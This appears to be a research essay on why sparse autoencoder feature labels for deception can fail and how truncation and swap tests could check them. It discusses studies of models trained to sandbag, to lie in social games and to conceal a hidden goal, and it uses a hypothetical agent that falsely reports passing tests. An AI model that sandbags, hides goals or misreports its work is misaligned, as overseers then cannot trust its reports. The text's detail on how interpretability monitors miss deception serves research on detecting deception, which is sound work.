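Even the two high scores don't quite measure lie detection, because impostors sometimes tell the truth and the role is available to the model from the start. A feature that tracked the impostor role would get a high AUROC without responding to lies. The data set from Hollinsworth and colleagues separates role from truth, so it would be a better test of these features.

False alarms damage a label as much as misses do, though they receive less attention. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested Goodfire features on two models that members of the same research team had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on the tests in one of these models, but its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. In the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was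 not sandbagging, the most active feature on the tests was "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

### Four explanations for a dormant label

If a feature labelled "deception" stays at zero while a model tells an obvious lie, there are at least four possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

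The display window may have been too short. A feature that tracks lies may then have a bland label such as "claims about party membership", and a search for "deception" would miss it.

The corpus used to explain the features may have contained no lies like those in the transcripts. A pipeline that draws on web text will collect novels, fraud trials and political commentary, and the explainer will describe those. If the corpus lacks such lies, longer passages from it won't help.

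An SAE's dictionary, the full set of features it has learned, may not include a feature for the act of lying. The model might represent lying through a combination of many features, or in a form that an SAE doesn't capture. In either case, no labelling method can find a single feature for lying.

Finally, the text may not settle the matter, as with an introspective falsehood.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
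| --- | --- |
| The display window was too short | A feature with some other label separates lies from honest twins. The explainer labels it correctly after seeing longer versions of the same passages. |
| The corpus held no such lies | A feature with some other label separates lies from honest twins. Longer passages from the old corpus don't improve its label, but adding transcripts with lies does. |
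| The dictionary has no feature for lying | No single feature separates new lies from their twins, but a classifier that reads the full activations does. |
| The text does not settle the matter | Careful readers of the complete transcript can't agree on whether it contains a lie, and learning more about the model changes their verdict. |

The explanations can overlap, since labeling a feature correctly might require both longer passages and a better corpus. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run every feature in the dictionary on the transcripts, not just those with promising labels, and confirm any discovery on lies about other subjects. Removing or swapping the earlier text would then show whether the feature depends on it.

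The Secret Agenda transcripts include the model's role, so they show whether its speech is false. But it's unclear whether the speech is deceptive in the usual sense, because the model has been instructed to win a game and its listeners are fictional players. A feature for deceiving a real person might be inactive for good reason, as it might be for an actor on stage.

An SAE can also lack a feature because its training text had few examples of the behaviour. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took SAEs trained on a base model's activations and trained them further on chat data. This raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the SAEs' reconstruction of it from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, so the original SAEs had already captured most of the direction. Lies by an assistant are probably rarer in ordinary text than refusals,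 so the gain could be larger for lying, though the study did not test this.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that a dictionary can also lack the feature someone is looking for. It searched all 32,768 features of an SAE for differences between refusals and wrong answers. It found a group of features for the language of refusal, including apologies and polite phrasing. For made-up answers, it found only features for topic, phrasing and format. A short display window can't explain this, because the search compared how active the features were and did not rely on labels. However, a model that makes up an answer may not believe the answer is false, so the result doesn't rule out a feature for lying.

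In contrast, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared the same kind of input under truthful and deceptive instructions and found a few features that were strongly active under one and nearly inactive under the other. At least some dictionaries therefore contain features that switch between the truthful and deceptive conditions, but these features may represent the instruction in the prompt rather than anything about the false answer.

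### The case that the window is not the main fault

The dormant Gemma Scope features may respond to words about deception, which is a simpler explanation for their inactivity than missing context. The labels "misinformation in news contexts" and "falsehoods in political speech" describe subject matter, and a player's claim to be a loyal Liberal doesn't mention misinformation or falsehoods. If the labels are accurate, a longer display window would produce much the same ones. It would be a mistake to expect such a feature to respond when the model itself deceives someone.

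Research on reasoning suggests that this kind of mistake is common. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had often taken such features to represent reasoning itself. They selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set.

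The first test inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with a feature into text without any reasoning. This alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those percentages include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, but in most of the main combinations, a third or more of the features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

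For features that passed, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to construct counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and it paraphrased genuine reasoning to try to stop the feature from activating. It had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three examples of each. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

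Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. They write an activation from reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions with an average squared length of 1. The SAE rebuilds h while paying a penalty λ on the total strength of its features. The share of the varied part that survives, measured by squared length, is on average at most

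√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

At u = 1 the bound is about 48%. If the same variation is spread over four times as many directions, u doubles and the bound drops to about 5%. Each direction then contributes too little to be worth the penalty for keeping it, while the cue is concentrated in one direction and is easily kept. This simplified model covers how an SAE encodes an activation, not how it learns its features.

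Lying could well fit this pattern. Lies vary widely in content, but some come with stock phrases such as "let me be completely transparent". An SAE might keep a feature for the phrase and lose most of what the lies have in common. A 32-token window would be long enough to show the phrase and label the feature correctly. The same two tests would also be worth adding to the procedure for deception labels, by inserting the phrases into honest replies and paraphrasing the lies without them.

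The researchers cut all their inputs to 64 tokens, so features that need more context could not be selected, and the study provides no evidence about them. The standard for passing was also strict. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would survive ten rounds of a determined search for counterexamples. The study is still good evidence that features with impressive labels are often responding to surface wording.

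Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether SAEs lose information about lying by comparing classifiers trained on the full activations of Gemma 2 27B with classifiers trained on its 131,072 SAE features. They trained the classifiers on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a data set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on Liars' Bench, a separate benchmark with quite different lies. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. For the two right-hand columns, they trained on half of each test set instead of on DolusChat. They also appended a question about whether the last response was deceptive, and read the activations there.

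| What the model lies about | DolusChat: activations | DolusChat: SAE features | Same test set: activations | Same test set: SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own properties, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

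SAE features did about as well as full activations throughout. This means little in the DolusChat columns, because both were near chance or worse on three of the four test sets. The right-hand columns are more informative and suggest that the SAE preserves most of the usable signal. But those classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of lie, so they could also have relied on that set's wording.

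These classifiers combine thousands of features, so they could succeed even if no single feature in the dictionary could accurately be labeled "lying". Moustafa and colleagues did not use labels, and they averaged activity over the whole response, which would dilute a short burst at the false claim. Still, their comparison makes it less likely that deception labels fail because the SAE has discarded the relevant information.

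The short window could still cause labels to miss deception in features that nobody has thought to test. If a dictionary contains a feature that compares a claim with something thousands of tokens earlier, the feature's label probably describes the claim and doesn't mention deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues' keyword search would have missed this feature, and Ma and colleagues would have excluded it by cutting their text to 64 tokens.

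## Measuring how much earlier text a feature depends on

To find out whether a feature compares a claim with something thousands of tokens earlier, a researcher can change the earlier text, run the studied model again, and check whether the feature's strength at the claim changes. A label can't show this. The two main methods are truncation, which removes the earlier text, and the swap test, which alters one fact in it. Neither needs an explainer or a scorer.

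### Truncation

Take a token at which the feature is active, and let f(full) be its strength there when the model has read the whole transcript. Then run the model on only the last k tokens, ending at the same token, and let f(k) be the new strength. The ratio is

r(k) = f(k) / f(full)

A ratio near 1 means that the last k tokens activate the feature about as strongly as the full text does, while a ratio near 0 means that the feature depends on earlier text. The ratio can exceed 1 if the removed text was suppressing the feature. Repeating the test for several values of k gives a curve, and the value of k at which the curve rises shows roughly how far back the necessary text is.

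For the matched pair, suppose the model has two features besides the completion and lie-tracking features. A test-run feature is active when an agent mentions tests that it ran earlier, whatever the result. A failure-memory feature continues to represent that some tests failed. The table gives invented feature strengths at the word "pass" in the transcript with three failed tests.

| Feature | Last 32 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 5,000 tokens | All 6,000 tokens |
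| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Test-run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Failure-memory | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Lie-tracking | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

For the completion feature, r(32) is 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95, so a 32-token display window contains nearly everything the feature depends on. For the lie-tracking feature, r(2,000) is 0.02 and r(5,000) is 0.95, which is consistent with the test results being about 4,800 tokens before the claim. But the test-run and failure-memory features have almost the same curve. Truncation shows that all three features depend on something between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens back, but it doesn't identify what each one depends on.

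### Side effects of cutting text

Cutting the transcript to 32 tokens also moves the word "pass" from position 6,000 to position 32 and puts an ordinary mid-document token at the start of the text. This can matter a lot, because models often treat the start of a text differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that language models produce a few enormous values at particular tokens, which then attract attention from later positions. In Llama models these values occur mainly at the first position, and a group of 62 SAE features was active almost nowhere else. Excluding that position from Llama 3.1 8B reduced the share of activation variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so that model's large values can't be confined to the first token.

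A sensible precaution is to put the usual beginning-of-text token in front of every shortened text and ignore the first few positions after it, but this may not be enough for a model like Qwen.

Shortening a text also gives the model less context overall. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal series from Anthropic, compared the features active in English paragraphs with those active in the French versions. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. The overlap was usually higher for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. When the English and French texts were unrelated, it was lower for the last sentence. Jermyn and Gurnee take this as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in a text. They did not test individual features, but their result suggests that removing several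 paragraphs could change many features even if no single fact in them was important.

The SAE may be unreliable at one of the two lengths, because activations at positions far beyond its training sequences can look different from those it was trained on. An SAE trained on 128-token sequences may still reconstruct activations well up to about 200 tokens in a later layer, while one for an early layer gets worse soon after the training length. Many agent transcripts are far longer than the sequences used to train SAEs. For example, the Gemma 2 9B SAEs in the standard pipeline's tests were trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the transcripts in the matched pair.

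If the SAE reconstructs the activation at token 6,000 badly, f(full) is unreliable, and so is every ratio calculated from it. Plotting the SAE's reconstruction error against position before running the test can reveal this problem. If the error rises sharply after token 1,000, a feature that seems not to need distant text may be one that the SAE no longer detects reliably at later positions.

### The swap test

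The swap test keeps the length the same and changes one distant fact, as in the matched pair. Let f(failed) and f(passed) be the feature's strength at "pass" in the transcripts with and without failed tests. The swap effect is

s = (f(failed) − f(passed)) / max(f(failed), f(passed))

The value of s ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the fact made no difference. If the feature is zero in both transcripts, s is undefined, and the pair provides no evidence about what the feature depends on when it is active.

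The next table repeats the invented strengths for "All tests pass" and adds the strengths at the word "fail" in two transcripts that end in "Three tests fail".

| Feature | "Pass", tests failed | "Pass", tests passed | "Fail", tests failed | "Fail", tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 8.0 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Test-run | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Failure-memory | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
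| Lie-tracking | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

The lie-tracking feature has a swap effect of (6.0 − 0.3) / 6.0 = 0.95. The test-run feature, which could not be distinguished from it by truncation, has a swap effect of 0, and the completion feature has one of 0.01. The lie-tracking feature's result is strong, but the failure-memory feature's is higher, at 0.98.

The last two columns separate them. The failure-memory feature is active whenever tests have failed, whatever the agent claims. The lie-tracking feature is active when the claim and the record disagree, including when the agent reports failures that never happened. A single number captures this:

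I = [f(failed, "pass") − f(passed, "pass")] − [f(failed, "fail") − f(passed, "fail")]

For the failure-memory feature, I = 3.9 − 3.9 = 0. For the lie-tracking feature, I = 5.7 − (−5.6) = 11.3. A large value shows only that the feature tracks a conflict between claim and record, which an honest mistake could also produce.

### Why the swap test is the stronger evidence

If the two versions of the tool output have the same number of tokens, both transcripts in a swap have the same length, and the word "pass" is at position 6,000 in each. The transcripts also share the same opening and final passage, so start-of-text effects are the same, and the swapped fact must have caused any difference in the feature's strength. A poor SAE can still hide a real effect by leaving the feature at zero in both transcripts.

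Truncation also misses cases where earlier text has switched a feature off, because it starts from a token where the feature is active. A swap can find these cases because it compares two transcripts without assuming which one will activate the feature.

The swap test requires knowing which fact to change. A swap effect of zero applies only to that fact, and the feature could still depend on something else in the transcript. The edited twin also has to stay consistent. If the agent remarks at token 3,000 that the three failures are unrelated to its work, that remark has to change too, and any swap effect could then come from the remark rather than the tool output. It therefore makes sense to use truncation first to find roughly where the relevant text is, and then the swap test to identify what in that text matters.

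A swap also needs a control, because irrelevant changes can have effects too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied probes, which are classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples. Their probes estimated whether a statement was true. One kind of example described a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and then stated that the children were wet. The researchers defined the premise effect as

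premise effect = p(statement, after the premise) − p(statement alone)

where p is the probe's estimate that the statement is true. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, and expressed the resulting change as a multiple of the premise effect. The multiple should be zero, but text that had no bearing on the statement often changed the estimate anyway.

The same ratio would work for a feature. In the matched pair, the control could change the test suite's running time from 41 seconds to 58. If that changed the lie-tracking feature by 0.4 (another invented number), and changing the test result changed it by 5.7, the ratio would be 0.07. A ratio near 1 would mean that the feature responds about as much to trivial edits as to the fact in question.

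### Earlier uses of the method

Researchers used this kind of test on language models before SAEs became a common way to interpret them. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) adapted it from neuroscience, where researchers had compared brain responses to the same passage after different contexts. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, kept the second part of each and replaced the first part with passages drawn at random from elsewhere in the novel.

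They then tracked how quickly the difference between the original and altered versions faded in each unit of the network. A unit's timescale was the number of shared words it took for the difference to fall by about half. Of the 635 units they could measure, about 70% had a timescale under three words, and only about 13% had one over seven. Most units also depended little on the earlier text if it ended in a full stop.

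An LSTM has no attention, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The procedure is still a useful compromise, because it preserves positions, as a swap does, without having to guess which fact matters. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) later used word swaps to estimate how far back large language models combine information, in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*.

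### An "eye" feature that needs a face

Some SAE features clearly depend on context, although over short distances. In the October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) examined pictures made of text, including some in SVG, a format in which each line of code describes a shape. They found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in a face drawn with keyboard characters, and on the small circles used as eyes in an SVG face.

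An @ sign alone did not activate the feature. The model first had to read enough of the drawing to predict a face. The top two lines of the head were enough in the keyboard version, and one large circle was enough in the SVG version. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped activating because the rest of the face now came after the eyes, too late for the model to use.

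The effect was weaker in a more complicated drawing of a dog, which they tested on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model. When they moved one of the eye circles to the top of the code, the feature's activity on that circle fell. The other parts of the eyes, which still came after the dog's body, continued to activate it. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose features until the researchers moved it after the eyes.

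These results are preliminary, and the relevant text was only a few lines away, but they show that a feature can respond to what a piece of text means in context even when the piece itself contains no clue. They also complicate the argument against short windows, because an explainer could correctly label this feature "eyes" from the prose examples alone, without seeing why it was active on a circle. Similarly, an explainer might correctly label a feature for lying from sentences such as "he lied to her", even if a short window didn't show why the feature was active on an agent's false report. The labels would still not show that these features depended on context.

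### Persistence is a different measurement

Some research looks forward from an activation instead of back. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a feature's direction stays raised after the feature activates. For feature j, let pⱼ(t) be the projection of the activation at token t onto the feature's direction, meaning how far the activation points that way. Persistence after τ tokens is

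Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ(t + τ) | fⱼ(t) > 0] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ(t) | fⱼ(t) > 0] − E[pⱼ])

E is an average over tokens, and the condition after the bar restricts it to cases where the feature was active at token t. A value of 1 means the signal is still as far above its usual level as it was when the feature activated. A value of 0 means the signal has returned to its usual level.

The researchers applied this to ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using documents of up to 1,024 tokens and lags of up to 512. As a control, they joined sentences from different sources into shuffled documents, so that each sentence still made sense but the document had no continuing subject.

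Median persistence fell roughly in proportion to τ^(−β), with β about 0.32 in natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 in shuffled ones. If the curves followed this rule exactly, persistence after 256 tokens would be about 17% of its value after one token in natural text, and less than 1% in shuffled text.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether past feature strengths help reconstruct later activations. They took each feature's strength from τ tokens earlier, multiplied it by a fitted weight and added the result to the SAE's reconstruction. At τ = 1, this removed 0.89% or 0.61% of the remaining error in Pythia, depending on the type of SAE, and about 0.40% in Gemma. At τ = 16, it removed only about 0.02% in Gemma. Past strengths from shuffled documents gave no improvement, so this small effect depends on the real context.

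Features differed widely in how long their signals lasted. Depending on the model and SAE, between 76% and 91% of them had a positive weight at a lag of one token, and the rest carried nothing forward. Because of this variation, the researchers designed an SAE that learns a separate timescale for each feature.

A feature can have high persistence without depending on distant text. For example, in a long article about muscle cars, a muscle-car feature with an average projection of 0.5 might rise to 4.5 when it activates and still be at 2.5 after 200 tokens. Then R(200) = (2.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is high. But each paragraph mentions cars again, so the last 32 tokens might be enough to activate the feature at any point. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling removes the later mentions as well as the continuity.

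A feature can also depend on distant text but barely persist. The lie-tracking feature might have an average projection of 0.5, reach 6.5 at "pass" and fall back to 0.8 ten tokens later. That gives R(10) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (6.5 − 0.5) = 0.05, even though the feature depends on a fact 4,800 tokens back. Anyone looking for deception features among the most persistent ones would miss it. The study would probably have excluded this feature anyway, since it kept only features that activated at least 256 times.

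### The missing test on deception features

No known study truncates or swaps earlier text to test an SAE feature for deception or intent when the deciding fact is far back, though one may exist. This measurement is needed to tell whether short windows mislabel such features, so for now there is no good evidence either way. Public feature pages can't provide it. For example, Neuronpedia's page for a feature in Llama 3.3 70B uses 128-token prompts, so the activations it shows can't depend on anything further back.

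The nearest published test on SAE features is probably *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. It gave models a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked whether it was true. The statement stayed the same across prompts, but one prompt described the model as an honest assistant and another as a dishonest one that must always be deceptive. The researchers recorded features at the last token before the answer. Features under a neutral prompt stayed close to those under the honest prompt, while the deceptive prompt caused a much larger shift. This suggests that the content of the instruction mattered, and not just its wording.

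But the instruction explicitly mentioned deception and was only tens of tokens back, so a 32-token display window would probably include much of it. In the matched pair, the decisive text is a test result that doesn't mention honesty.

The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* ran each reply through the model without the conversation that led to it, which is close to a truncation test. The 43 features therefore can't have needed the earlier text. One was often active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question, so they may be responding to the wording of evasive replies. The effect disappeared in the full conversation, but this may be only because the post averaged over all of it, which could have hidden a signal in the reply. The replies also differed in wording, so this was not a swap test.

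Probes provide better evidence that distant text can matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider only to users whom the system prompt marked as enterprise. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free users.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They put the same yes-or-no questions to the model with no earlier text and after long conversations, and supplied both answers to each. Their margin score adds up how much further the true answer lies along the direction than the false one:

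margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. After a conversation in which an assistant came to describe itself as a god, the margin for questions about chakras turned negative, so the false answers now looked more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%, and the margin stayed roughly the same. Science fiction stories changed the margins much less than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part.

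This raises a problem for the swap test as well. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people who interpret SAE features usually assume a feature means the same thing throughout a text. If a direction can reverse its meaning during a conversation, a feature labelled "false statement" from short passages might be active on true statements later on. A large swap effect could then mean that the earlier text changed what the feature represents. Testing the feature on unrelated true and false statements inserted at the same point would help check for this.

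The missing test would not take very much compute. Five hundred matched pairs of 6,000-token transcripts contain 6 million tokens, fewer than the 10 million that the standard labelling pipeline reads, although long transcripts take more compute per token. Writing consistent pairs and finding an SAE that works at that length would be harder than running the test. If no feature in the dictionary responded to the swap, a short display window could not explain why deception labels fail on transcripts like these. If a feature labelled "claims that a task is complete" had both a large swap effect and a large value of I, its label would need to mention the conflict with the earlier record.

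## Writing and scoring labels from longer text

Once a swap test shows that a feature depends on a distant fact, the text given to both the explainer and the scorer needs to include that fact. Extending the display window to the whole transcript would include it, but other methods take less compute. A longer window also helps little if the corpus contains no lies or the scoring test is too easy.

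### Corpus and collection context

An explainer can only describe passages that the pipeline has collected, so the first step is to choose the corpus. For deception features, the corpus should include conversations and agent runs in which a model says something false, as well as honest runs on the same kinds of task. Some suitable material already exists, such as the Among Us statements from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

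Ordinary text should stay in the corpus too. If every document contained a lie, even a feature for bullet points would be active only in deceptive documents, and an explainer could easily mislabel it as a deception feature. News reports about fraud are also useful, because they show whether a feature responds to the topic of deception or to the act.

The collection context then has to include both the claim and whatever earlier text makes it false. Luo and colleagues labelled features using a context length of 1,024 tokens and about 2 million tokens from the Pile. The features with the longest-lasting signals tracked subjects such as cosmology and population-based cancer research, and the examples they chose to discuss all scored above 0.85. An explainer can therefore label a feature that stays active through a long passage on one subject, although a single clause about cosmology might have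 been enough to produce the label.

There is better evidence that very short passages can leave out context a feature needs to activate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran models on 128-token sequences and extracted each token that activated a feature, along with the ten tokens on either side. Many features stopped activating when the model read only the snippet. The researchers dropped every feature that activated on fewer than 90% of its snippets, which excluded 51% of the features in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% in those with about a million.

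These figures probably overstate how many features need more context. Each feature had 15 snippets, so two failures were enough to exclude it, and some failures may be side effects of moving a token close to the start of the text. But the researchers acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features that don't depend on longer contexts. A feature that needs a test result from 4,800 tokens earlier would not have passed.

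### What to show the explainer

Suppose the lie-tracking feature is active on the word "pass" in 40 transcripts like the false one in the matched pair. There are at least five ways to present these transcripts to an explainer. The token counts are rough, and all but the first depend on the transcript.

| What the explainer sees | Tokens per example | Are the failed tests included? |
| --- | --- | --- |
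| One long window | 6,000 | Yes |
| The whole final turn | A few hundred | No, because the tool output is in an earlier turn |
| A summary of the earlier text, plus the last 32 tokens | About 500 | Only if the summary mentions them |
| Three retrieved passages of 100 tokens, plus the last 32 tokens | 332 | Only if the search finds them |
| The altered passage and the last 32 tokens, from both halves of a matched pair | About 250 | Yes |

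With a long window, nobody has to guess which earlier text matters. But the explainer must find one line of tool output in each of 40 long transcripts and identify it as what they have in common. If the explainer has already produced the explanation "claims that a task is complete", it may not search the earlier text for another one.

No published study appears to compare labels written from 32 tokens with labels written from several thousand. Among the studies discussed here, only Paulo and colleagues directly compared display windows, and they describe the changes in length as slight. Their finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence about windows of 1,000 tokens or more.

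The prompt may need to change along with the window. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) studies SAEs that compute one strength for a whole 128-token passage. It prompts the explainer to find a pattern in "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and instructs the scorer not to look for a single trigger word. Similar instructions could help with long-range features in ordinary SAEs, but mentioning intent may also encourage an explainer to find it where there is none.

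Showing whole turns avoids cutting a message off in the middle and would be enough to reveal a lie that contradicts something earlier in the same message. It isn't enough for most agent transcripts, where the evidence usually comes from a tool and the claim from the assistant.

Summaries are short, but the model writing them has to choose what to include before anyone knows what the feature responds to. It might reasonably leave out three failed tests in a run that was mostly about documentation. Worse, it might repeat the agent's claim that all tests passed, and the summary would no longer show the contradiction.

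Retrieval has a similar problem if it searches for text that resembles the claim. A search for "tests" would probably find the failed run. But in the Secret Agenda game, a search for text like "I am a Liberal" might return other players' speeches instead of the model's role assignment. It would be better to select text by its effect on the feature. A researcher could divide the 6,000 tokens into 60 blocks of 100, replace each block in turn with neutral text of the same length, and show the explainer the three blocks whose replacement changed the feature's activation most. This takes 60 runs of the studied model per transcript, or 360,000 tokens, but the explainer reads only 332 tokens.

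Matched pairs give the explainer the clearest evidence because they show the feature strong in one version and weak in the other. As in the swap test, someone has to know which fact to change. The input should also include the two versions that end in "Three tests fail", or the explainer might label the failure-memory feature "false claims that tests passed".

### The cost of longer passages

The costs in the table are Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 for a million features, scaled by the number of tokens in the 40 examples. This scaling assumes that cost is proportional to that number and that the price per token stays the same. The costs exclude running the studied model on longer text.

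| Passage length | Tokens in 40 passages | Cost per million features | Cost for 200 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 1,280 | $200 | $0.04 |
| 1,024 | 40,960 | $6,400 | $1.28 |
| 6,000 | 240,000 | $37,500 | $7.50 |

The starting figure may be too low. In the same paper, detection scoring costs $588 per 100,000 features at about 17,000 input tokens per feature, which is roughly $0.35 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,280 example tokens alone would cost about $440 per million features, and using passages of 6,000 tokens would raise that to about $83,000.

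The expense is a good reason not to use long passages for every feature in a dictionary, but they are affordable for a short list. Someone investigating deception might have 200 candidate features. Explaining all of them from complete transcripts would cost less than $20, and scoring each label on 100 passages of 6,000 tokens would add about 21 cents per feature, or about $42 for all 200.

Fitting this much text into one prompt may be a bigger obstacle than paying for it. The 240,000 tokens are nearly twice the limit for Llama 3.1 70B, the standard explainer. Using ten transcripts instead of 40 would reduce the total to 60,000.

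### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Pipelines commonly use three methods to test a label:

- In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.
- In detection, the scorer reads the label and several passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
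- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are on tokens that don't.

Simulation uses the most tokens. For 100 passages, even its more efficient version needs about 105,000 input tokens, compared with 17,000 for detection and 19,600 for fuzzing. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fitted passages, fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

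Different scoring methods can give the same label very different scores. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it described the active words well and their context badly. A deception label could have the same fault. Given "All tests pass" with "pass" marked, the scorer can easily confirm that the word belongs to a claim about tests, whether or not the claim is true.

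For detection and fuzzing, balanced accuracy is a useful measure:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Ordinary accuracy can mislead when the two groups differ in size. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench scores each label on 14 windows of 21 tokens, 10 of them drawn at random. A scorer that rejected every window would usually be right about those ten, so its accuracy would be about 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

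### Random and matched negatives

The choice of inactive passages, or negatives, matters even more. Suppose an explainer has given the lie-tracking feature the label "claims that tests pass". The test contains 100 active passages, all ending in a false "All tests pass", and 100 random inactive passages, one of which happens to include an honest claim of this kind. The scorer accepts all the active passages and rejects 99 of the others:

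½ × (100/100 + 99/100) = 0.995

Now replace the random passages with matched negatives, the honest twins of the 100 active passages. They end in the same words, so the scorer accepts all of them too:

½ × (100/100 + 0/100) = 0.50

The label's score has fallen from nearly perfect to no better than chance, although neither the label nor the feature has changed. The next table adds a correct label, "claims that tests pass after a test run failed". The table assumes the scorer makes no mistakes when it can see the test results and accepts half the claims when it can't.

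| Label | Scoring window | Random negatives | Matched negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that tests pass | 32 tokens | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Claims that tests pass | 6,000 tokens | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Claims that tests pass after a test run failed | 32 tokens | About 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claims that tests pass after a test run failed | 6,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a short window, the wrong label scores higher than the correct one if the negatives are random, and every label scores 0.50 if they are matched. In the matched case, the scorer reads identical text for true and false claims, so if it accepts a share p of the false claims, it must also accept a share p of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore ½ × (p + 1 − p) = ½. The correct label scores higher only when matched negatives are combined with a long scoring window.

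Random and matched negatives also need separate scores. If they were mixed equally, the label "claims that tests pass" would score about 0.75, which would seem reasonable compared with the standard pipeline's median detection score of 0.74.

Writing an honest twin for every passage takes work, and some researchers use an automatic approximation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 "harder negatives" per feature, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Paulo and colleagues suggested a test like this. For the lie-tracking feature, the similar feature might be the completion feature, whose passages include many honest claims, so the harder negatives could expose a label that was too broad. But the scorer in *Massive Activations* is given at most 33 tokens, which is still too little text to confirm a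 correct label for a long-range feature.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

A good score may not show that the label was useful. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features from GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the feature was strongest at the middle token, because the pipeline had centred the passage there. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels.

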